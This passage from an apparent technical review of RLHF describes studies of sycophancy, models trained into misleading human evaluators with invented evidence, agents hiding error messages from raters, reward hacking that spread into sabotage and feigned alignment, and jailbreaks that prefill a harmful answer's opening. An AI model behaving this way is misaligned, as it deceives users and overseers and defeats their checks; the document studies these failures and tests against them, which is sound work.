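|---|---|---|
| Includes a claim with the question | Move towards the claim, and further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger | Rank the sources in much the same order, often with larger differences |
| Objects to a correct answer without giving a reason or an alternative | Mostly give up 20% of answers or fewer, and almost none of the firmest fifth | Released models give up more than half of loosely held answers and 6–52% of the firmest fifth |
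| Objects by naming a wrong answer | Mistral keeps its firmest answers, while Llama 3.1 gives up about half at every level of firmness | Give up 61–100% of answers |

Deference to a claim in the prompt is already present after pretraining. Yao and colleagues compared how the base and released versions of models ranked different claims, and the two versions agreed in 196 of 200 comparisons. Some of the effect is not really deference, because just mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the influence of a professor's endorsement.

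The tendency to give way to an objection that comes with no argument arose mainly in post-training, but not always in the preference stage. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave way most often, and DPO then reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, it grew through SFT, DPO and the final stage. Preference training can therefore strengthen or weaken this form of sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues' rule predicts, but nobody has measured whether the rule explains the difference between these two models.

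The finding doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause either. If the SFT examples came from models that had learned to give way from human ratings, imitation could pass the habit on, as may have happened with ChatGPT's goblins. Yao and colleagues also cite a conflicting study from 2026, by Blank and colleagues, in which giving way increased mainly at the preference stage. The conversation results from Yao and colleagues cover only three base models and two-turn exchanges, and they did not test models that reason before answering.

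A developer can run both tests on the model saved after each training stage. If the SFT model already abandons correct answers, the example conversations are a better place to start looking for the cause than the reward model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a released product involved GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

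OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction one point above flattery, while user ratings put flattery two points ahead. With weights of 80% and 20%, the correction leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, flattery leads by 0.2, and training now pushes the other way. (OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.)

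Several checks preceded the release:

- Offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. None of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

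OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The trial had measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures are close to the approval that the new signal rewarded, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that won approval in the wrong way.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to invite some users to try updates early.

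OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

Flattery at this scale was obvious within days. Mistakes in difficult work can go unnoticed for much longer, and training may make them harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by giving people tasks with known answers but withholding the answers.

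In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. In both tasks, people earned more for correct judgements.

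Wen and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models with PPO and compared how people judged the models' answers before and after training. In the table, the share of wrong answers accepted covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
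| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After the second kind of training, evaluators did worse than random guessing. They also became more confident in their mistakes.

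The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence and arguments that were consistent but untrue. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for, but still failed on harder inputs. None of this requires an intention to deceive. If evaluators are more likely to accept a wrong answer that comes with a quotation, and the reward model has learned the same weakness, training makes the model use such quotations more often.

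The programming result is not strictly about RLHF, because Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, since evaluators in a trial had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Because the reward came from tests, the experiment also shows a risk of RLVR with weak tests.

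Wen and colleagues then tried a detector that uses a model's internal states. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance here. A detector's success at catching deliberately trained deception is therefore weak evidence that it will catch misleading habits a model acquires through ordinary training.

Developers can copy the experiment's design, using tasks with known answers, evaluators who don't know those answers, and the usual time limits. If approval rises faster than accuracy, or people accept more wrong answers than before, training has made the model more persuasive without making it more correct. The experiment used small models and short time limits, so the size of the effect in other systems is uncertain. Evaluators with an hour per passage would probably make fewer mistakes, but each label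 would take them about 20 times as long.

### Work that raters cannot see

Giving raters more time doesn't help if they can't see the evidence. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In their main example, an agent tries to install software and the installation fails. The agent can leave the error message in the log or redirect it to where the user won't see it.

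Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 to the user and a failed one −1. A rater who sees the error message scores the attempt at −1. A rater who sees a clean log might think success 80% likely, and so value the attempt at

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Hiding the message raises the apparent value from −1 to 0.6, while the real value stays at −1. RLHF would then train the agent to hide errors. A more suspicious rater, who thought success only 10% likely, would value the clean log at −0.8, so hiding the message would still help the agent, but less.

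Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Write J for a policy's average real value and J′ for its average value as raters estimate it. The two are related by

J′ = J + overestimation − underestimation

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which raters value its work too highly or too low. RLHF with unlimited comparisons leads to the policy with the highest J′. If that policy has a lower J than the truly best one, it must make up the difference in appearance. Either raters overestimate it more, or they underestimate it less.

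Lang and colleagues call the more harmful pattern deceptive inflation, in which the policy leads raters to overestimate its performance even more. In overjustification, the policy makes the outcome worse for the user in order to correct an underestimate. For example, an agent might fill its log with needless detail to prove that it did the work, when the user would prefer a short log. The theorem assumes that raters always see the same thing when the same events occur, and that they choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, applied to what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues regard the second assumption as optimistic, because real raters make other mistakes.

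More comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem, since the theorem already assumes unlimited data. Training could in principle correct for the missing evidence if developers knew exactly what raters believed when they saw each log. Lang and colleagues found that this correction sometimes recovers the correct rewards. In other cases, very different rewards fit the same choices, and picking the wrong ones can do unlimited harm. Developers also rarely know raters' beliefs so precisely.

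Giving raters more information is more practical. Developers can record an agent's commands in a log that the agent cannot edit, and run the installed program before asking for a rating. Search engines and AI assistants can also help, as they did for Liu and colleagues' raters, but only if the rater can check the results. Some researchers have proposed training models to reveal what they represent internally about events the rater cannot see, an approach called eliciting latent knowledge. Lang and colleagues describe it as an unsolved problem.

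### Rating advice after seeing the result

Sometimes raters can't judge an answer well until they see its consequences. A shopper can say at once whether a chatbot was helpful, but learns only later whether the television it recommended was a good choice. Rewarding the immediate rating encourages answers that raise expectations. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the outcome. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and might harm people, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what the user does next and what results.

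They tested it on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the prices and features of three options, and the user had to ask about them. A choice that failed the user's requirement scored −1, and choosing nothing scored 0. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $400 and the user bought a suitable one for $500, the score was 0.8.

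When the evaluator rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the advice fell, eventually below zero, meaning users would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when none did. When the evaluator saw a simulated purchase and its result before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the chatbot said that no option met the requirement.

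The method works because the simulator predicts the result from the facts about the product, not from the chatbot's description. An exaggerated description can still persuade the simulated user to buy, but it no longer changes what the evaluator learns afterwards. The simulator's prediction may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot improve it by misdescribing the product.

Liang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the user, the evaluator and the simulator, so their training results are based on simulated ratings. In a separate online study, human participants were more satisfied with chatbots trained on hindsight ratings and made better choices. Although the training used only shopping conversations, the hindsight models also did better on outside tests of truthfulness and invented facts, while models trained on immediate ratings did worse than before training.

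Shopping is a favourable case, because the product can be checked against a list of features to see whether the customer got the right one. A simulator would have to do much more to show an evaluator the results of career advice or a new tax policy, and its errors would become errors in the reward. Real outcomes are safer where they arrive quickly. For example, a developer could ask customers for a second rating a month after the purchase and compare it with the one they gave on the day.

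### Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

The 2024 lecture that called RLHF algorithms universal optimizers also gave choosing between two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a task that raters could not judge. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 150 years. Two proposed proofs appeared on 20 November 2026.

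Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one he had developed with the AI model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He also posted a short outline, which made little sense to specialists. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the outline read as though an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

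The other was a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) reported that his fellow mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). That morning, an expert rater who relied on reading would have had good reason to prefer Masullo's draft.

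Alpöge's proof was the one that mathematicians could confirm, and they did so within a day. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently listed the necessary checks in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the result of each one:

1. The formal statement is correct. It came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it.
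2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, which guards against a fault in any one of them.

The last check mattered more in 2026 than it once had. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had recently helped people find several bugs in Lean's central checker and its alternatives. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner therefore built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

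People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. He also found that about 38 of the 290 papers OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. A separate written argument needs its own check, because an AI translating it into Lean may replace a faulty step with a different one that works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof it accompanied.

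So mathematicians solved the lecture's problem by replacing the comparison of proofs with a program whose result doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is, rather than by making raters better at comparing. Developers can use such a program in RLVR to train for correct proofs, though they would still need people to judge which of two correct proofs is clearer or more illuminating.

That route requires an exact definition of success and fixed rules for testing it. Nobody has written either for good career advice, a fair summary of a political dispute or a sound plan for a company. A developer could write a program to score such answers, but it would check only features that usually accompany quality, as the two simple tests did in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Human judgement therefore remains the standard for these tasks. Developers can measure how often their raters accept wrong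 answers on similar tasks with known solutions, but they can't directly check whether the error rate is the same on tasks without them.

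## Checking what else the training changed

Most tests of a trained model score the quality of one answer at a time, but preference training can also cause changes that no single answer reveals. The model may give nearly the same answer every time, sound more certain than its accuracy justifies, or behave well only in conversations like those in its training data.

### How much variety training removes

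To measure variety, researchers generate several answers to the same prompt and compare them. They count distinct word sequences to see whether the wording differs. To compare meaning, they use a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used models built on LLaMA 7B to generate 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradicted or implied each other, showed no real difference between the two models.

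RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar prompts. On the hardest test, instructions with several steps, its performance fell much less. On easier shifts, such as from Reddit posts to news articles, both methods lost about the same amount, though RLHF still performed better. Kirk and colleagues concluded that current methods involve a tradeoff between generalisation and variety. But their clearest evidence for better generalisation and for lost variety comes from different tasks, since they found no meaningful loss of variety in the models that followed instructions. They suspect that their measures of variety work poorly on long answers.

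More recently, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared three seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI released a saved model from every training stage. The Think version was trained on reasoning examples written by two other models, and the Instruct version on data from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to RLVR. The table shows how much variety of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

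| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the lost variety disappeared when the model was trained to imitate examples (SFT), rather than when it was trained on preferences (DPO). DPO removed little variety from Think, perhaps because little was left after SFT. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety, so broader examples can partly reverse the loss.

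Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers, on tasks where a program could check them. About 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. The narrowing is less welcome in story writing, where an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories had become much more alike.

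On the story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so word counts alone would not have revealed the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a sign of collapse when entropy, the spread of rewards and the share of unique word sequences all fall together, but the Olmo 3 results show that developers should also track variety of meaning.

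### Why preferences favour the usual answer

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that part of the cause lies in the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward typical text, the reward for answer y becomes

r(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

where π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the exact solution to the training objective gives

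π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality / β)

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the reference model produces the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If α is four times β, training raises the ratio of their probabilities to the fifth power, from 1.5 to 7.6, so the first joke appears 88% of the time.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, and the fitted α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but not that they are wrong to do so. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical. The fitted values use probability per token, so they don't give the size of the effect in the formula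 for whole answers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the objective can narrow the range of a model's answers even if the rewards are accurate. If two answers start out equally probable and β is 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

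A different problem arises when two correct solutions earn the same reward. If the reference model writes one 15 times as often as the other, the optimal policy will too, however small the penalty weight β is.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that always wrote the same number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The exact solution to the training objective would have kept the base model's proportions. Unless those proportions were already extreme, the optimisation method must also have contributed to this result.

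Strengthening the penalty by raising β lowered both quality and variety in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation runs. Developers therefore can't assume that a stronger penalty will keep the policy's variety closer to the reference model's, even though in theory it should.

### Ways to restore variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues found that this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety of asking for one answer at a time on poems, stories and jokes. In one test it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

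Most of that gain came from asking for several answers at once. In the same experiments, asking for a list without probabilities gave about 60% of the improvement on stories and nearly 90% on jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, and sometimes did worse. Asking for a plain list is therefore a sensible first attempt.

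These results qualify Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that developers cannot recover variety after training. The only change these researchers tried after training was turning off the model's written reasoning, which made little difference to variety and lowered accuracy on hard tasks.

Developers can also reward variety directly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a classifier to find which answers to a prompt have the same meaning. They multiply each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two use different ones, the matching jokes each keep two-thirds of their score and the others keep all of theirs.

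They applied this method, called DARLING, to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model averaged 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. Quality was also higher with DARLING, which had a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.7% for GRPO. This suggests that keeping a wider range of answers during training helped the model learn to give better ones.

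GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards of answers that already score above a chosen threshold. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks the most probable good answer, z, and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β ln(π₀(z) / π₀(y))

A good answer that is 15 times rarer than z gets an extra 2.7β, exactly enough to make the two equally probable in the solution. With this change, the model wrote 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs on the number task. On creative chat prompts, MARA produced 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, but the embedding measure showed no improvement. MARA also relies on the reward model's scores to identify good answers, so if bad answers pass the threshold, it makes them more common too.

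*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the policy produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward.

A model's answers can be too varied as well as too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct the error in either direction. The right amount of variety depends on the task. If a model simulates survey respondents, its answers should vary about as much as real people's do, but if it gives drug doses, it should always give the same answer to the same question.

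### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers can read confidence from the probability the model gives its answer, or ask the model to state a percentage, and the two results can differ.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the error is their average, 12.5 points.

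Pretrained models often do well on this measure, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, warns that RLHF models may lose the advantage. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the calibration error on multiple-choice questions was 0.7 points for the pretrained model and 7.4 points after post-training. Yao and colleagues cite several later studies in which post-trained models were more confident than accurate.

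The sharpening that reduces variety can also cause this error. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. If a bias towards typical answers squares the ratio of these probabilities, the first answer's probability rises to 84%, but that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Reward models make this worse when they penalise hedging, and all five that Fein and colleagues tested did so.

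Developers can partly repair calibration without more training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities, largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration. A temperature of 2 would undo the squaring in the example. Chatbot users rarely see these probabilities, so the percentage the model states in its answer matters more to them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that in RLHF models the stated percentage was usually a better guide than the probabilities, though still imperfect.

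Other repairs change the reward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models preferred answers with high stated confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. One remedy in the paper adds confidence statements to the reward model's training pairs, so it learns to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Calibration improved, and quality stayed close to that of ordinary PPO.

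Where a program can check answers, the reward can include a penalty for misplaced confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, and use the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns only 0.40. A plain reward for correctness would pay 0.70 in both cases, so the model would have no reason to be honest about its doubts. The best average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of question that were not in the training data.

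Developers can compute this reward only for questions with known answers. They have to hope that the calibration learned on those questions carries over to advice or political analysis, and they have few ways to test whether it does.

### Safety training and an answer's first words

A chat model's good conduct may depend on only the first few tokens of its answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that chat models and their base models gave to each token of harmful answers, and found that they differed mostly in those first few tokens.

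They then had base models begin each answer with a refusal. Llama 2 7B, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, but to only 5% when its answer had to start with "I cannot fulfill". Conversely, the chat model often continued a harmful answer if someone wrote the first few words for it.

The training objective helps explain why. A base model has been trained on many refusals and can continue one convincingly, so RLHF only has to make the opening of a refusal more likely. Raising its probability from 1% to 99% adds about 4.5 nats of KL divergence, and the rest of the refusal adds none. Once the model refuses nearly every time, raters see few harmful answers, so the model gets little training in how to stop one partway through.

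To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This made it much harder to get a harmful answer by supplying the model's opening words. The experiment in the 2024 lecture was meant to address the same weakness, using DPO to teach models to break off an unsafe answer and start again. Both studies used older models, but developers can easily repeat the test on a new one.

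### From cheating on code to wider misconduct

Bad behaviour that a model learns on some tasks can spread far beyond them. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. One method was to end the program early with a signal that all the tests had passed.

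At about the point when the model learned to cheat, tests showed that it also became more likely to misbehave in other ways, none of which the researchers had trained it to do. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

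The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests, but much of the misconduct remained in agent tasks, where a model uses tools and takes several steps. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in the safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. With the last measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but showed much less of the other misconduct. This is probably because the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and permission weakened the association.

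The cheating came from rewards checked by a program, not from human preferences, and the researchers made it more likely by describing the tricks in advance. The result is therefore better evidence of what reward hacking can lead to than of how often it does so. Wang and colleagues cite other recent work in which learned shortcuts developed into wider misconduct and persisted through later safety training.

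### When good conduct carries over

Anthropic's later work suggests that the content of the training matters more than its resemblance to the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce misconduct in older Claude models. Training on scenarios like those in a test improved the test score, but separate audits showed no matching gain. Teaching a model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas worked far better, and its own misconduct in a set of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

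The success does not mean Anthropic has solved the problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Narrow training can have broad effects. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this for cultural values, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. In some, for example, one option favoured personal independence and the other favoured the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, leaving out all questions about work and family. The models soon favoured the trained side on those topics too, and eventually did so when answering in their own words.

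As training continued, the models also increasingly chose the trained side even when instructed to take the other. Before training, they could usually answer from either side on request. The change occurred with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and was stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained models only to recognise which view each answer expressed. This restored much of their ability to follow the instruction and mostly preserved their default preference. A developer can therefore give a model a default view without making it unable to represent others, but has to test both the default and that ability.

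These values may spread, while character training often stays narrow, because the same value decided the answers to the cultural questions on every topic, and every training example favoured the same side. The chat training that failed to repair agent behaviour covered only one kind of situation. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, so developers have to measure how far a particular behaviour carries over.

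### What to test before and after training

A developer should run the same tests on the base model, the model after SFT, the model after preference training and the final model, using the same sampling settings each time. Otherwise a change in temperature may look like an effect of training.

| What to measure | Which tasks | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of meaning across about 16 answers per prompt | Stories, brainstorming and disputed questions | Answers become more alike even though their wording varies |
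| Variety among correct answers only | Code, mathematics and precise instructions | The model uses fewer correct methods, not just fewer wrong ones |
| Default view, and ability to argue another on request | Choices on which reasonable people differ | The model gives its default view whatever the instruction |
| Calibration of probabilities and of stated percentages | Questions with known answers, including subjects absent from the preference data | Confidence rises more than accuracy |
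| Refusals after a harmful opening | Harmful requests for which the tester supplies the first words of the answer | The model refuses normally but continues the supplied opening |
| Cheating, sabotage and false reports of success | Coding and tool use with flawed tests, as well as chat | Conduct improves in chat but not in agent tasks |
| Conduct in unfamiliar situations | Scenarios by writers who have not seen the training data | Scores improve only on tests that resemble the training |

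Each test needs enough examples to detect the change in question. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500. With 36 independent trials, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 500, the margin is about 4 points. That is still too wide to detect rare misconduct, so tests for sabotage need many more trials.

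## Can any behaviour be specified by preferences?

RLHF can be a universal optimiser only if, for every behaviour, some pattern of choices between answers distinguishes it from the alternatives. Comparisons of single answers can specify many behaviours, including some that never appear in ordinary text. They are not enough when a goal depends on how much better one answer is, on many answers together, or on things that raters don't see. Raters can often specify these goals by comparing larger units than single answers, but the labels then cost more, and some goals also need a different training method.

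### Training a model to take back an unsafe answer

The 2024 lecture based its claim on an experiment in which models learned to withdraw what they had just written. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gave two base models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a special reset token. When a model writes this token, the software removes the model's earlier text from the user's view, leaving only the new answer that follows. The removed text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer answer.

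Training began with SFT. Zhang and colleagues took prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe answer, and cut off the unsafe answer at a random point where the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 already judged it unsafe. The model learned to continue from there with the reset token and then the safe answer. They did not train it to write the unsafe text, which would have made that text more likely.

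They then built two kinds of preference pair for DPO.

| Purpose | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage a needed reset | Start of the unsafe answer, reset token, safe answer | The unsafe answer |
| Discourage a needless reset | The safe answer | Start of the safe answer, reset token, unsafe answer |

About 90% of the training data (12,260 pairs) concerned general helpfulness, and the other 1,367 pairs concerned safety. The next table shows how the models responded to 1,033 harmful prompts.

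| Training | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: resets | Gemma: unsafe answers | Gemma: resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 5.3% | | 10.6% | |
| SFT with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 5.2% | | 10.8% | |
| SFT and DPO with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

For Llama, unsafe answers fell from 5.3% to 1.5%, mainly because of preference training, since the model almost never reset after SFT alone. After preference training, its score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, did not fall. When attackers wrote the first words of a harmful answer for the model, resets cut their success rate from 85.0% to 2.6%. However, the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, selected the training pairs and judged the results, so the test could not reveal the classifier's own mistakes.

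Llama reset on half of the harmful prompts, although without resets it gave unsafe answers to only one in 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets were needless, and their pairs may explain why. In every pair meant to discourage resets, the rejected answer ends unsafely. No pair compares a safe answer with one that resets and then gives another safe answer, because Zhang and colleagues left such pairs out for simplicity. The comparisons therefore specified the main behaviour but not whether to reset when the answer was already safe. On harmful prompts, resetting delayed the first visible word by about a second, though the models virtually never reset on other prompts.

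In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) let the model delete only its last few tokens, so that the user doesn't lose pages of good text because of one bad sentence. After SFT, an AI critic scored the model's own answers. A safe answer earned 1 and an unsafe one −1. A successful correction also earned 1, a failed one −0.2 and a needless one −0.5. These scores address the detail that the earlier pairs left open. Across five models, harmful requests from a collection of chatbot conversations succeeded 1–2% of the time after this training, compared with 24–28% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 14–17% after SFT on corrections alone. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same. But the researchers wrote the scoring rules and nobody compared answers, so the study is better evidence about reinforcement learning than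 about preferences.

Preference training also works outside conversation. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) lists robotics, games and image generation among its uses. Two examples are the simulated robot's backflip and the image generators trained with online DPO. Both tasks suit comparisons well because a rater can see the whole result within seconds.

### Every policy is the best one for some reward

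The formal case for universality uses the formula behind DPO. Take any policy π with the same support as the reference model π₀, meaning that both give a probability above zero to the same answers. Then give each answer the reward

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

The exact solution to the training objective multiplies π₀(y) by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the result. For this reward, that factor is π(y) / π₀(y) times a constant, so the optimal policy is the chosen one, π(y). If raters followed the Bradley–Terry model with the same reward, enough comparisons would determine that reward.

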